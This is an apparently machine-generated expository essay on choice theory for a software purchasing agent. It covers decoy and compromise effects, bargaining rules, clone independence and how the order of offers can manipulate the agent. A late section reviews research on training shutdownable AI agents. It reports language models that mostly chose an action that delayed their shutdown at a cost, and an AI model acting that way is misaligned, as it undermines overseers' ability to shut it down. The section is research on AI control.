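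The same thing happens in the version with deferral. If S is an ordinary menu item, the agent always has something to compare, so it buys X or Y even without a decoy. Gerasimou argues against listing "choose nothing" when the agent defers only because it can't compare the options, since it hasn't judged doing nothing to be better than any of them. He thinks listing it is reasonable when the options may be too unattractive to take. For a software agent, whether to list S is a formatting decision, and it determines whether D has any effect.

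Lombardi (2009), in *Reason-based choice correspondences*, proposed a rule under which a decoy can affect the choice even after the agent discards it. The agent first discards every dominated option. It then drops a surviving option x if another survivor dominates every option on the original menu that x dominates, and at least one more.

With S on the menu, L(X) = {S} and L(Y) = {D, S}. Since L(Y) strictly contains L(X), the agent drops X and picks Y. An option that both X and Y dominate goes into both sets, so it can't remove the difference that D makes.

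Whenever some option on a menu dominates another, Lombardi's rule keeps only options that Gerasimou's rule also keeps, and sometimes not all of them. On the menu of all five contracts, without S, L(X) is empty, L(E) = {A} and L(Y) = {D, A}. Gerasimou's rule keeps Y and E, because each dominates something, while Lombardi's keeps only Y. Lombardi characterizes the rule with six conditions, one of which is close to the attraction effect. It requires that if the agent keeps only Y from {Y, D}, and X beats neither Y nor D in a pair, the agent also keeps only Y from {X, Y, D}.

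Under Lombardi's rule, adding a decoy for X, B, cancels the effect of D. On the menu {X, Y, D, B}, L(X) = {B} and L(Y) = {D}. Neither set contains the other, so the agent may again pick either contract. Lombardi's doctoral thesis, *Essays on behavioural economic theory* (2007), illustrates this with two digital cameras, one cheaper and one of higher quality, each with an inferior version of itself. The number of decoys doesn't matter, because even if the seller of Y added ten more inferior versions of Y, none of which X dominated, L(Y) would still lack B.

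Decoys can also eliminate a middle option. X, Y and E are mutually incomparable, so both rules keep all three. Suppose the supplier adds B and F, where F is a pricier version of the very large plan and scores (0.5, 12). Then X dominates B and E dominates F, but Y dominates neither and drops out.

### Leading an agent round in a circle

Lombardi's thesis describes an employee who picks lunch from a local restaurant's menu on three successive days. On the first day, the menu has two lunches the employee can't rank and an inferior version of the first, so the employee picks the first. On the second day, the menu has the second lunch, an inferior version of it, and a third lunch, and the employee picks the second. On the third day, the menu has the third lunch, an inferior version of it, and the first lunch, and the employee picks the third. Under either rule, the agent's strict choices from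 pairs can never form a cycle, but adding a different decoy each day produces one.

The employee loses nothing by this, and Lombardi doesn't regard the choices as irrational in any serious sense. But a supplier who charges for each switch could make them expensive. Suppose the purchasing agent holds X, each switch costs it 0.1 on both models, and it treats whatever contract it holds as an ordinary menu item.

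| What the agent holds | What the supplier adds | What the agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| X (10, 1) | E after one fee (0.9, 12.9), with F as decoy | E |
| E (0.9, 12.9) | Y after two fees (3.8, 5.8), with D as decoy | Y |
| Y (3.8, 5.8) | X after three fees (9.7, 0.7), with B as decoy | X |

The agent ends up with the contract it started with and is 0.3 worse off on each model, even though it picked an undominated option from every menu. Neither rule prevents this, but Gerasimou's rule for defaults does, because an agent that holds X would refuse E in the first round.

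### A menu item as the reference point

Under the rules so far, a decoy matters only when the agent has no settled choice between X and Y. *Revealed (P)Reference Theory* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2015) allows for a stronger effect. In its model, an item on the menu may serve as a reference point. The agent then considers only the options that are better than the reference on every criterion, and picks the one with the highest value on a single utility function. If the menu has no reference point, the agent applies that function to every option.

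Suppose the purchasing agent uses its two models as the criteria and a weighted average, with a weight of 0.6 on slow growth, as the utility function. X then scores 6.4, Y 4.8 and D 3.8. From {X, Y}, with no reference point, the agent picks X every time. If the supplier adds D and D becomes the reference point, the agent rules out X because X scores 1 under fast growth and D scores 5. Y is better than D under both models, so the agent picks Y.

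The decoy has reversed a definite choice, which cannot happen under Gerasimou's rule or Lombardi's. The reversal also shows that a full ranking protects an agent only if the agent applies it to the whole menu. This agent has a completion and follows it, but D determines which contracts the agent compares with it.

Gerasimou doubts that the evidence supports reversals of this kind. In most experiments, each person sees only one of the two menus. The results can therefore show that more people choose Y when D is present, but not that anyone who reliably picked X would have switched. People who had no settled choice to begin with could produce the same figures.

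The model also makes less definite predictions about new menus than the other two. On {X, Y, D, S}, the agent picks Y if D is the reference point and X if S is, because both contracts beat S and X has the higher average. Ok and colleagues infer reference points from the agent's choices instead of fixing them in advance, so the model leaves open which contract the agent will pick. One solution, proposed in *A Theory of Reference Point Formation* (Kıbrıs, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov, 2018), is to rank options by how conspicuous they are and make the most conspicuous one the reference point. A supplier facing such an agent would want to display its decoy prominently.

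The reference model excludes a related pattern, the compromise effect, in which people favour an option more once it lies between two extremes. The purchasing agent would show this effect if it was willing to pick X from {X, Y} but picked only Y from {X, Y, E}, where E is the very large plan.

The argument relies on Ok and colleagues' Reference Consistency axiom. When an agent's choice from a menu conflicts with its choices from pairs, the axiom implies that some item on the menu accounts for the conflict. If a smaller menu keeps this item and at least one option the agent chose from the full menu, the agent must make the same choice among the options that remain. Neither X nor Y can be that item, because the agent doesn't pick only Y from {X, Y}, so it must be E. But if E is the reference point, the agent can consider only contracts that are better than E on both models, which excludes Y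 because it scores 6 under fast growth and E scores 13.

Y dominates D but not E, so D can have an effect that E can't. Gerasimou's and Lombardi's rules don't produce the compromise effect either, but they don't rule it out. Both allow the agent to choose X, Y or E, so an agent that favoured the middle contract would still be following them. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) derives the attraction and compromise effects from bargaining between criteria.

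*Theory of Product Differentiation in the presence of the Attraction Effect* (2011), by the same three economists, models a monopolist designing a menu for such customers, who differ in how much they value quality. Normally the monopolist can't charge the buyers who value quality most all that the premium version is worth to them, because they would switch to the basic one. The attraction effect can relax that constraint, and may let the monopolist sell each type the efficient quality and keep the entire surplus. The paper also finds that having more susceptible customers might raise consumers' welfare as well as profits, so here too the decoy isn't always bad for buyers.

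### Telling the rules apart

The table shows which contracts an agent might buy under each rule. The last row assumes that slow growth has a weight of 0.6 and that D is the reference point whenever it is on the menu.

| Rule | {X, Y} | {X, Y, D} | {X, Y, D, S} | {X, Y, D, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any undominated option | X or Y | X or Y | X or Y | X or Y |
| Gerasimou, forced choice | X or Y | Y | X or Y | X or Y |
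| Gerasimou, with deferral | nothing | Y | X or Y | X or Y |
| Lombardi | X or Y | Y | Y | X or Y |
| Ok and colleagues | X | Y | Y | Y |

An auditor with repeated access to an agent could use these menus as a test. If D shifts the agent to Y and adding S undoes the shift, Gerasimou's rule fits and Lombardi's doesn't. If the agent reliably picks X from the pair and Y once D is present, neither rule fits. B is also useful, because it restores the tie under both rules, whereas in the reference model the agent picks Y or X depending on which decoy it takes as its reference point.

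An agent may also respond to decoys without checking for dominance. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows how this can happen when an agent credits options for their full rank on each attribute, not just for coming first. Suppose the purchasing agent gives a contract one point for every contract it outranks on a model, and weights slow-growth points by 0.6 and fast-growth points by 0.4. X beats Y by 0.6 to 0.4. When D is added, X outranks two contracts under slow growth and none under fast growth, for a total of 1.2. Y outranks one under slow growth and two under fast growth, for a total of 1.4. Y gains a point on each model because it outranks D on both, while X gains a point only under slow growth because D ranks above it under fast growth. A developer who combines several models' rankings by adding up points could build this weakness into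 an agent by accident.

All these calculations assume that the agent can buy D. Gerasimou's rule excludes options that the agent can't have, so a contract marked "sold out" should make no difference. In the model in *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), however, noticing either Y or D brings the other to mind, which favours Y even if D is visible but unavailable. The paper cites experiments that found such an effect in people. Whether a software agent behaves this way may depend on when it filters its data. If it removes unavailable contracts before it compares anything, a sold-out D can't affect the choice. If it checks availability only after working out which contracts dominate which, the supplier can use a nonexistent contract as a decoy.

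## Adding extreme options or near-copies

An agent can protect itself against a decoy like D by discarding dominated contracts before it compares the rest. This doesn't help against an extreme option or a near-copy, because no other option on the menu dominates it. The effect of adding one depends on how the agent chooses among undominated options. Some selection rules are designed to balance the models, and others choose at random.

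E, the very large plan, scores (1, 13) and is extreme in the direction of fast growth. A new contract, G, is a starter plan with a large discount and steep charges for extra data. It scores (30, 0.5) and is extreme in the opposite direction. Another new contract, Y′, is a near-copy of Y. It scores (3.9, 6.1), slightly worse than Y if growth is slow and slightly better if growth is fast.

### Fallback bargaining

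De Clippel and Eliaz treat a choice between conflicting criteria as a negotiation between two "selves", each with its own ranking of the options. For the purchasing agent, the selves are the two models. An option gets one score from each model, equal to the number of options on the menu that it beats there. The agent keeps the options whose lower score is highest:

C(M) = the options x in M that maximize min(s₁(x), s₂(x)),

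where sᵢ(x) is the number of options in M that x beats on model i.

On the menu {X, Y}, each contract beats the other on one model and loses on the other. Both have a minimum score of 0, so the agent may pick either. If the supplier adds D, X scores 2 and 0, Y scores 1 and 2, and D scores 0 and 1. If the supplier adds E instead, X scores 2 and 0, Y scores 1 and 1, and E scores 0 and 2. The agent picks Y in both cases because its minimum score is 1 and the other contracts' minimum is 0.

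The name comes from an equivalent procedure in which each self starts with its favourite option. If the favourites differ, both selves fall back to their top two, then their top three, until the lists overlap. With E on the menu, the favourites are X and E, so the selves fall back to their top two, {X, Y} and {E, Y}, which overlap at Y.

Only ranks matter, so E doesn't need to be extreme. Y′ also ranks below Y under slow growth and above it under fast growth, so adding it makes the agent pick Y too. A seller of X could make the agent pick X by adding a near-copy of X that scores (10.1, 0.9). In effect, the agent picks the middle option, so the supplier can change its choice by adding options that shift the middle.

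The number of additions matters too. G puts X in the middle, so the agent picks X from {X, Y, G}. With both E and G on the menu, X and Y tie again, and adding a second plan like G would make the agent choose X. Similarly, one decoy for each contract leaves a tie, but a second inferior version of Y would make the agent choose Y. Under Lombardi's rule, even ten inferior versions of Y would make no difference.

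De Clippel and Eliaz prove that fallback bargaining is the only rule that satisfies five conditions, among rules that ignore labels, treat the two selves equally and use only their rankings of the options on the menu:

1. The agent never keeps a dominated option.
2. If one of the agent's picks dominates a newly added option, the agent now keeps exactly those earlier picks that dominate the new option.
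3. The agent never keeps two options if a third lies between them on both rankings.
4. If the supplier removes an option that was not the agent's only pick, the agent still keeps at least one of its earlier picks.
5. Suppose the agent keeps two options, and removing some third option would make it drop one of them. Then removing some third option would also make it drop the other.

The second condition is a strong form of the attraction effect, and the third is closely related to the compromise effect. The theorem therefore assumes both effects and shows what they imply for an otherwise consistent agent. The third condition rules out an agent that adds the two scores instead of taking the lower one. Such an agent would keep all of X, Y and E. The second rules out an agent that discards dominated options before counting. That agent would ignore D, but adding E would still make it pick Y.

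A second theorem, which needs some extra conditions, covers an observer who sees the agent's choices but not the rankings behind them. For example, if the agent is undecided between every pair from a trio, it must pick exactly one of the three. Once it has picked Y as the compromise between X and E, a fourth option can become its sole pick only if the agent would also choose that option over Y when offered just those two.

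Both theorems are restricted to two selves. If no option in a trio dominates another, two rankings must list the three in opposite orders, so one option is always in the middle. With three models, there may be no such option. If the models rank the options x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, every option comes last once, and an agent that scored each option by the lowest of its three counts would keep them all. De Clippel and Eliaz justify the restriction by supposing that people can attend to only a few criteria at a time, but a software agent with many forecasts need not have that limit.

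### Measuring options against the best and worst on the menu

Unlike fallback bargaining, minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, takes into account how far apart the scores are. An option's regret on a model is the menu's best score on that model minus the option's own score. The agent picks the option whose largest regret across models is smallest.

| Menu | Option | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
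|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X, Y} | X | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| | Y | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| {X, Y, E} | X | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| | Y | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| | E | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The agent picks X from the pair. Adding D doesn't change this, since a dominated option can't raise the best score on any model. But adding E raises the best fast-growth score from 6 to 13. This makes X look much worse, so the agent switches to Y. Adding E reverses a definite choice, whereas fallback bargaining only broke a tie.

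A supplier who wants to sell Y can use a less extreme contract than E. Any added contract that scores above 7 under fast growth and no more than 10 under slow growth makes Y's largest regret smaller than X's. But the agent may buy the added contract instead of Y. If E scored (1, 16), for example, its largest regret would be 9 and Y's would be 10, so the agent would buy E. Similarly, the agent picks G from {X, Y, G}.

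Minimax regret violates alpha, since the agent picks Y from {X, Y, E} but not from {X, Y}. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to the rule for this reason in 1954. One could defend the switch as a reasonable response to a real opportunity, since E changes what the agent could miss. This defence is weaker when the supplier chose E because the agent would never buy it from that menu. As with a decoy, the supplier might advertise E without being able to deliver it.

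Another way to balance the models is to rescale each model's scores so that the worst on the menu becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, then add them. On {X, Y}, each contract gets 1 from one model and 0 from the other, so they tie, as would any two incomparable options.

D breaks the tie in Y's favor by lowering the worst slow-growth score from 4 to 3. Y's rescaled slow-growth score rises from 0 to 1/7, bringing its total to 8/7, while X's total stays at 1. D widens the slow-growth range from 6 points to 7, so each point on that model counts for less. B, the inferior version of X, widens the fast-growth range instead, so the agent picks X. If both decoys are on the menu, the agent picks Y, because D widens the slow-growth range by a larger proportion than B widens the fast-growth range.

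Listing S, the option of buying nothing, lowers the bottom of the slow-growth range from 4 to 0 and the bottom of the fast-growth range from 1 to 0. X's total becomes about 1.17 and Y's becomes 1.4, so the agent picks Y even without D. S therefore has the same effect here as the decoy, whereas under Gerasimou's partially dominant choice it cancelled the decoy's effect.

Adding an extreme option can hurt the middle contract. On {X, Y, E}, X and E each total 1, but Y totals only 0.75, so the agent picks X or E. Y loses because it lies below the straight line between X and E, which is also why a coin flip between X and E can dominate it. If E were less extreme, scoring (1, 7), Y would total about 1.17 and win. A supplier who knows only that the agent "balances" its models therefore can't tell whether E will help or hurt Y.

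### Maximin and the bargaining solutions of Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky

Maximin, the worst-case rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, picks Y over X because Y's lowest score is 4 and X's is 1. An option's lowest score doesn't depend on the rest of the menu, so no addition can make the agent rank X above Y. The lowest scores of D, E, G and Y′ are 3, 1, 0.5 and 3.9 respectively, so the agent still chooses Y when they are added. The supplier can change the choice by adding a contract with a better worst case, such as (5, 5), but an agent with complete preferences would also switch to a better option.

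Maximin achieves this because it works like a complete ranking with some ties. But it uses only each option's score under its worst model, so the agent would turn down a contract that scored (1000, 3.9) and buy Y.

Bargaining theory has two well-known alternatives, both of which measure gains relative to the outcome if the parties don't agree. Here that outcome is the default, S, which scores (0, 0). John Nash's 1950 solution maximizes the product of the gains. The product is 10 × 1 = 10 for X and 4 × 6 = 24 for Y, so the agent picks Y. Nash assumed independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is the same as alpha for single choices. With the default fixed, an option's product doesn't depend on the menu, so adding options can't reverse the ranking of X and Y.

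Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped that condition in 1975. Their solution compares each party's gain with the most it could have gained. Both theories assume that bargainers can agree on lotteries, but they have simple counterparts for a finite menu. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky version, the agent divides an option's gain on each model by the best gain on the menu for that model, then picks the option whose lower fraction is highest.

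On {X, Y}, X's fractions are 1 and 1/6, and Y's are 0.4 and 1, so the agent picks Y. Adding G raises the best slow-growth gain from 10 to 30. Y's slow-growth fraction falls to about 0.13, below X's lower fraction of about 0.17, so the agent switches to X. The supplier has reversed the choice by adding a contract that the agent doesn't buy. Adding E to {X, Y} leaves the choice at Y. Dominated options never change the choice because they can't raise the best gain on any model.

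Neither solution protects the agent from a supplier who controls the default. If the default were an old contract that scored (3.5, 0), X's gains would be 6.5 and 1, and Y's would be 0.5 and 6. X would then have the higher Nash product, 6.5 to Y's 3.

The table shows what each rule picks from {X, Y} and from the menus that add one contract to it. The last column shows what the agent must be able to compare between the two models.

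| Rule | {X, Y} | with D | with E | with G | with Y′ | Comparable between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback bargaining | X or Y | Y | Y | X | Y | nothing |
| Minimax regret | X | X | Y | G | X | differences |
| Range rescaling | X or Y | Y | X or E | Y or G | X or Y′ | nothing |
| Maximin | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | levels |
| Nash | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | nothing |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Y | Y | Y | X | Y | nothing |

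Minimax regret requires a point on one model to be worth as much as a point on the other. If the developer doubled every fast-growth score, X's largest regret on {X, Y} would rise to 10 and the agent would pick Y. Adding the same amount to every score on one model doesn't change regret, but it can change the choice under maximin. If every fast-growth score were 5 points higher, X's worst score would be 6, Y's would be 4, and an agent using maximin would pick X.

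Assuming comparable scales is reasonable if the models are two forecasts of the same quantity, such as money saved, but harder to justify if one measures speed and the other safety. Range rescaling and the two bargaining solutions avoid this assumption by creating a scale from the menu or the default, though they still need meaningful differences within each model. Fallback bargaining needs only rankings, which de Clippel and Eliaz count as an advantage over the solutions of Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. But because it ignores the size of differences, a tiny change in a near-copy can affect it as much as E does.

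### Choosing at random

An agent could avoid having to balance its models by picking among the undominated options with equal probability. From {X, Y}, it buys each contract half the time. Adding D has no effect, because the agent discards it before picking. But Y′ is undominated, so adding it cuts X's chance from 1/2 to 1/3, and the agent buys some version of the medium plan two times out of three.

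Near-copies are easy to produce. The supplier can keep giving up a little on one model for a little more on the other to get (3.9, 6.1), (3.8, 6.2) and so on. With smaller steps, it could add 98 copies, none of which needs to be better than Y, and reduce X's chance to 1%.

An addition can also raise another option's chance of being chosen. Suppose the supplier adds Z, an improved medium plan that scores (4.5, 6.5), to {X, Y, Y′}. Z dominates Y and Y′, leaving only X and Z undominated, so X's chance rises from 1/3 back to 1/2. Theories of random choice often assume regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the chance of an existing one. Random choice from the undominated set violates this condition.

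Luce's choice axiom, a different condition, does not protect against near-copies. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), the axiom requires that the relative rate of choosing between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. An agent can satisfy it by giving each option a fixed positive number and choosing in proportion to those numbers. X and Y are equally likely to be chosen both before and after the supplier adds Y′, so the axiom holds in this case. X's chance of being chosen still falls, because Y′ takes its share equally from X and Y although Y′ competes only with Y.

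### Clone independence in voting theory

Elections have the same problem. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2025) describes the 1934 race for governor of Oregon, which the Democrat won with 116,677 votes while two Republicans, one running as an independent, split 182,442. Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the formal study of such cases in 1987, recalled winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Berker and colleagues note that the problem can also affect public rankings of language models, since a developer can enter a second version that differs only slightly from the first.

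A group of candidates is a set of clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of its members. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from a set of two or more always satisfies two conditions:

1. Some member of the set wins before the removal if and only if some remaining member wins after it.
2. Each candidate outside the set wins before the removal if and only if that candidate wins after it.

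For the purchasing agent, the models are the voters and the contracts are the candidates. Y and Y′ are clones on {X, Y, Y′}, since neither model ranks X between them. Fallback bargaining violates the second condition because it lets the agent pick X only when Y′ is absent.

The undominated set satisfies both conditions. An outsider can't rank between two clones, so if it dominates one of them, it dominates them all. Likewise, if one clone dominates an outsider, every clone does. Removing a clone therefore can't change whether an outsider is undominated, or whether at least one clone is. Violations come from how the agent picks one option from the undominated set.

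The definition of clones also covers options that are not near-copies. On {X, Y, D}, the slow-growth model ranks the contracts X, Y, D and the fast-growth model ranks them Y, D, X. X never comes between Y and D, so Y and D are clones. On {X, Y, E}, the rankings are X, Y, E and E, Y, X, so Y and E are also clones. If an agent is undecided between X and Y, a rule that is independent of clones and keeps both contracts from {X, Y} must also keep X when the supplier adds the decoy D or the extreme option E.

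*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives a version for random choice, in which an option's chance of being chosen can't depend on how many clones its rival has. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin between any two incomparable contracts. Y and E are clones on {X, Y, E}, so X's chance must be 1/2, as it is against either one alone. X and Y are also clones on that menu, so E's chance must be 1/2 too, which leaves Y with no chance of being chosen.

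An agent can satisfy this condition by picking one of its two models at random and buying the contract that scores highest on it. Under this rule, near-copies of Y can't reduce X's chance of being bought, and adding an option can't raise the chance of any existing one. But the agent never buys a contract that scores well on both models if another contract scores higher on each. A supplier could exploit this by adding E, which would take all of Y's chance.

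Clone independence doesn't determine which clone wins. Berker and colleagues give an example in which twelve voters choose among two clones, a₁ and a₂, and two other candidates. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, a₁ wins, although nine voters prefer a₂ to a₁. The rule is independent of clones but fails a stricter condition, composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose among the sets of clones first, treating each set as one candidate, and then to choose within the winning set. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), every rule that awards points by rank fails composition consistency.

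*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* applies the stricter condition to random choice. Suppose a rule gives one option a 1/2 chance and a pair of clones the other 1/2. If the rule would choose between the clones alone with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, their final chances must be 1/3 and 1/6. This condition matters to a buyer if the supplier earns more from one version of a plan than from the other.

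Real near-copies may not count as clones. Suppose the agent had a third model that scored Y at 5, X at 5.05 and Y′ at 5.1. X would come between Y and Y′ on that model, so Y and Y′ would no longer be clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that any voting rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates fails to be independent of approximate clones, however close the approximation. So a developer can't assume that protection against exact clones extends to every near-copy.

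### AI agents that choose at random

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training AI agents to choose at random between certain options, so that they won't resist being shut down. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

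Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it from the pair, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them stochastically. Bewley's agent would keep the status quo instead, but Thornley points out that some menus have no obvious status quo. On larger menus, the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another one there. It chooses stochastically among the rest (the undominated set), though Thornley doesn't require equal chances.

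Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend resources on resisting it.

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. But allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at each length, so it dominates resisting if we treat the two lengths as the plausible models. Thornley proves that POST, with some other conditions, implies Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives something up to shift probability between lengths. The main extra condition is that an agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't give something up to make some of them more likely. For example, someone with no preference among the ice creams on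 a prize wheel wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

The analysis of near-copies applies to such an agent when it chooses between trajectories of known length. Suppose it can be shut down after 50,000 or 100,000 steps and gives each length an equal chance. Adding another 100,000-step option wouldn't change those chances, because the agent takes the best option of each length. But a 100,001-step option would count as a new length and cut the chance of the 50,000-step trajectory from 1/2 to 1/3.

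Thornley argues that competent agents won't face such choices in deployment. Every action leaves at least a small chance of every possible length, and an agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that judgment. Every option is then a lottery over the same set of lengths. With some further conditions, Thornley derives complete preferences over these lotteries. The agent adds up an option's utility at each length and ignores how likely each length is.

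In one example, an agent can earn its user $1 immediately, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running and $0 if it isn't. Neither option is better at both lengths, so Neutrality leaves the choice open. The stronger rule compares the options' total payoffs across the two lengths, which are $2 and $3, so the agent invests. These totals don't depend on the menu, so decoys, extreme options and near-copies would have no more influence on this agent than on any other with complete preferences. They could still influence an agent that had learned Neutrality without the stronger rule, since it would choose at random in cases like this one.

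The published experiments test the earlier steps of the argument. Developers can train for stochastic choice by having the agent repeat a task many times and reducing its reward for choosing lengths it has often chosen before. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't just alternate. Thornley and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. The agents learned to vary the length and to perform well at whichever length they chose.

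*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger agents and language models. The first version, from April 2026, reported near-maximum neutrality for a fine-tuned language model. Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results, and in October they published new experiments with randomized orders. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always picking the same length and 1 means an even split between two. Four language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 after training with the method, and no more than 0.06 on average after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the randomness in the models' choices remained when the order was fixed.

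A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to delay shutdown. In one case, a model could do a task scoring 3 if shut down early and 9 if shut down late, or take an action that made late shutdown likelier but reduced these scores to 1 and 7. The action is a dominated option, and Qwen3-14B chose it in 87% of answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 68% after the special training. Gemma 4 12B improved least, from 98% to 93%. The special training lowered the rate for every model, but all four still chose the dominated option most of the time, so it would be premature to assume that they have the complete preferences that Thornley expects of deployed agents.

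Even a successful version would have drawbacks. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a grid world in which pressing a button gives the agent three more steps and lets it collect another coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, whereas a neutral one presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it judges performance separately at each length.

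Under Thornley's argument about deployment, there is no coin flip, but the agent would still give no weight to the chance of running longer. Thornley accepts that this can make the agent reckless. In one example, it steals $2 instead of earning $1 honestly, even though stealing makes early shutdown almost certain and probably loses the agent another $100.

Thornley also notes Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that developers could use similar conditions wherever an agent should have preferences within a context but not between contexts. The argument that every option has some chance of every length might not apply in those cases. If the agent gave each context an equal chance, a supplier could increase its share of the probability by splitting one context into two.

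## The order of offers when every model must approve a switch

A supplier that shows a menu lets the agent compare everything on it, but many suppliers make one offer at a time, and the agent must answer each before seeing the next. An agent that follows strict acceptance, as in Bewley's theory, takes an offer only if the offer dominates what the agent already holds.

*Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) studies a decision maker who works through a list in this way, keeping the current choice whenever the next item is incomparable with it. Mu characterizes all the choice patterns this procedure can produce and all the preferences that could explain a given pattern. An earlier version, *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (2019), presents the same procedure as a vote in which candidates challenge the current winner one by one.

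An observer who controls the order can detect incomparability easily. If the agent keeps X when X comes first and Y when Y comes first, neither dominates the other. With a fixed order, the observer may need a third option. Suppose A always comes before X, and X before Y. If the agent keeps X when it sees only X and Y, then Y does not dominate X, but X might dominate Y. Suppose the agent also gives up A for Y but keeps A when X is the only other offer. Then Y dominates A and X does not. If X dominated Y, it would also dominate A, so X and Y must be incomparable.

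### What the supplier can reach

Suppose the agent starts with s, and the supplier offers every option on a finite menu once. Each switch raises the agent's score on every model, so each new holding dominates all the earlier ones. The final holding is always undominated.

To prove this, suppose that some option z on the menu dominates the final holding h. Let g be what the agent held when the supplier offered z. Since h is either g or something that dominates g, z dominates g by transitivity, so the agent accepted z. But then h is either z or something that dominates z, so z can't dominate h.

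A supplier who chooses the starting point can obtain any undominated option by having the agent start with it, since the agent will refuse everything else. If the starting point is fixed at some option s, the agent ends with s or with something that dominates s, so it keeps s when nothing dominates it. Otherwise, the supplier can obtain any undominated option that dominates s by offering it first.

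The table applies this to the five storage contracts. The last column allows the supplier to withhold some of them.

| Start | Possible results if the supplier offers everything | Possible results if it may withhold offers |
|---|---|---|
| S (0, 0) | X, Y, E | S, X, Y, D, E, A |
| A (0.5, 2) | Y, E | A, D, Y, E |
| D (3, 5) | Y | D, Y |
| X, Y or E | the start | the start |

The supplier can offer the five contracts in 120 different orders. If the agent starts from S, 24 of those orders lead to X, 64 to Y and 32 to E. Y is the most common outcome partly because an agent that accepts D will later accept only Y. So even if the supplier picked the order at random, the agent would be more likely to end up with some undominated contracts than others.

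Repeating an offer achieves nothing, because an agent that refuses it once will always refuse it. If an offer doesn't dominate what the agent holds now, it can't dominate anything better that the agent holds later.

The supplier can leave the agent with a dominated contract by withholding offers. Starting from S, the agent accepts D and keeps it if the supplier never offers Y. The agent also ends up with D if accepting an offer ends the process, because it signs for D before it hears about Y. D is still better than S on both models.

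Choice theory calls this minimum guarantee non-deteriorating choice. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study choices that need only be at least as good as a reference option, which might be the status quo or the choice from the previous stage. An agent that never moves satisfies this condition, so it is a weak standard by itself. In a version for several people, the result must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available option is better for everyone. If we treat the models as the people, strict acceptance meets both requirements when the supplier offers every option.

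Bossert and Suzumura also show that if an agent's choices never imply a cycle of improvements, some complete ranking puts each choice at least as high as the reference option it replaced. A log of the agent's switches would therefore be consistent with complete preferences, even if the agent had refused many offers because it couldn't compare them with its current option.

The guarantee of an undominated result depends on using dominance as the test for switching. Echenique and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares the new option's worst score with the old option's best. Under that test, the agent would accept D from S but then refuse Y. It would end with a dominated contract even though the supplier had offered every option, so being more cautious about switching doesn't always protect the agent better. Echenique and colleagues prove that, when the status quo pays the same in every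 state of the world, their model can explain every pattern of choice that Bewley's can, and some others.

### Foreclosure

From S, the agent would accept X, the cheap plan that scores (10, 1). If the supplier offers the trial package A first, the agent's rule leads it to accept A and then refuse X, because A scores 2 under fast growth and X scores only 1. If no other offers follow, the company ends up with A, which scores 9.5 points less than X under slow growth and one point more under fast growth.

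The effect is permanent because the agent's refusals are permanent. After taking A, the agent may switch to D, Y or E, but it will never take X. Path independence makes it safe to keep every undominated offer until the end, and an agent that did so would still have X available when it chose.

A single contract, if offered first, can lead the agent to refuse every other contract on the menu. Suppose the supplier begins with a short-term plan K that scores (4.1, 1.1). X scores lower than K under fast growth, and Y, D, E and A all score lower than K under slow growth, so the agent accepts K and then refuses all five. K scores only 0.1 higher than Y under slow growth and 4.9 lower under fast growth.

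To block a rival's contract, a supplier has to match that contract's score on at least one model, and the supplier usually gives up least by matching the lowest score. Blocking X takes one point under fast growth, while blocking Y takes four points under slow growth or six under fast growth. A supplier can therefore exclude a contract with one bad score by giving the agent very little, but must give a lot to exclude a contract that scores well on every model.

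The agent can't avoid this by examining K more carefully, because K's scores are already correct. It would have to know which offers were coming, or wait to see more of them before accepting one.

### The default when the agent sees everything at once

*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) separates the influence of the default from that of the order. The agent sees the whole menu. Without a default, it picks the option with the highest utility. With a default x, it first discards everything outside a constraint set Q(x), which contains x and the options that count as clearly better than x. It then picks the remaining option with the highest utility.

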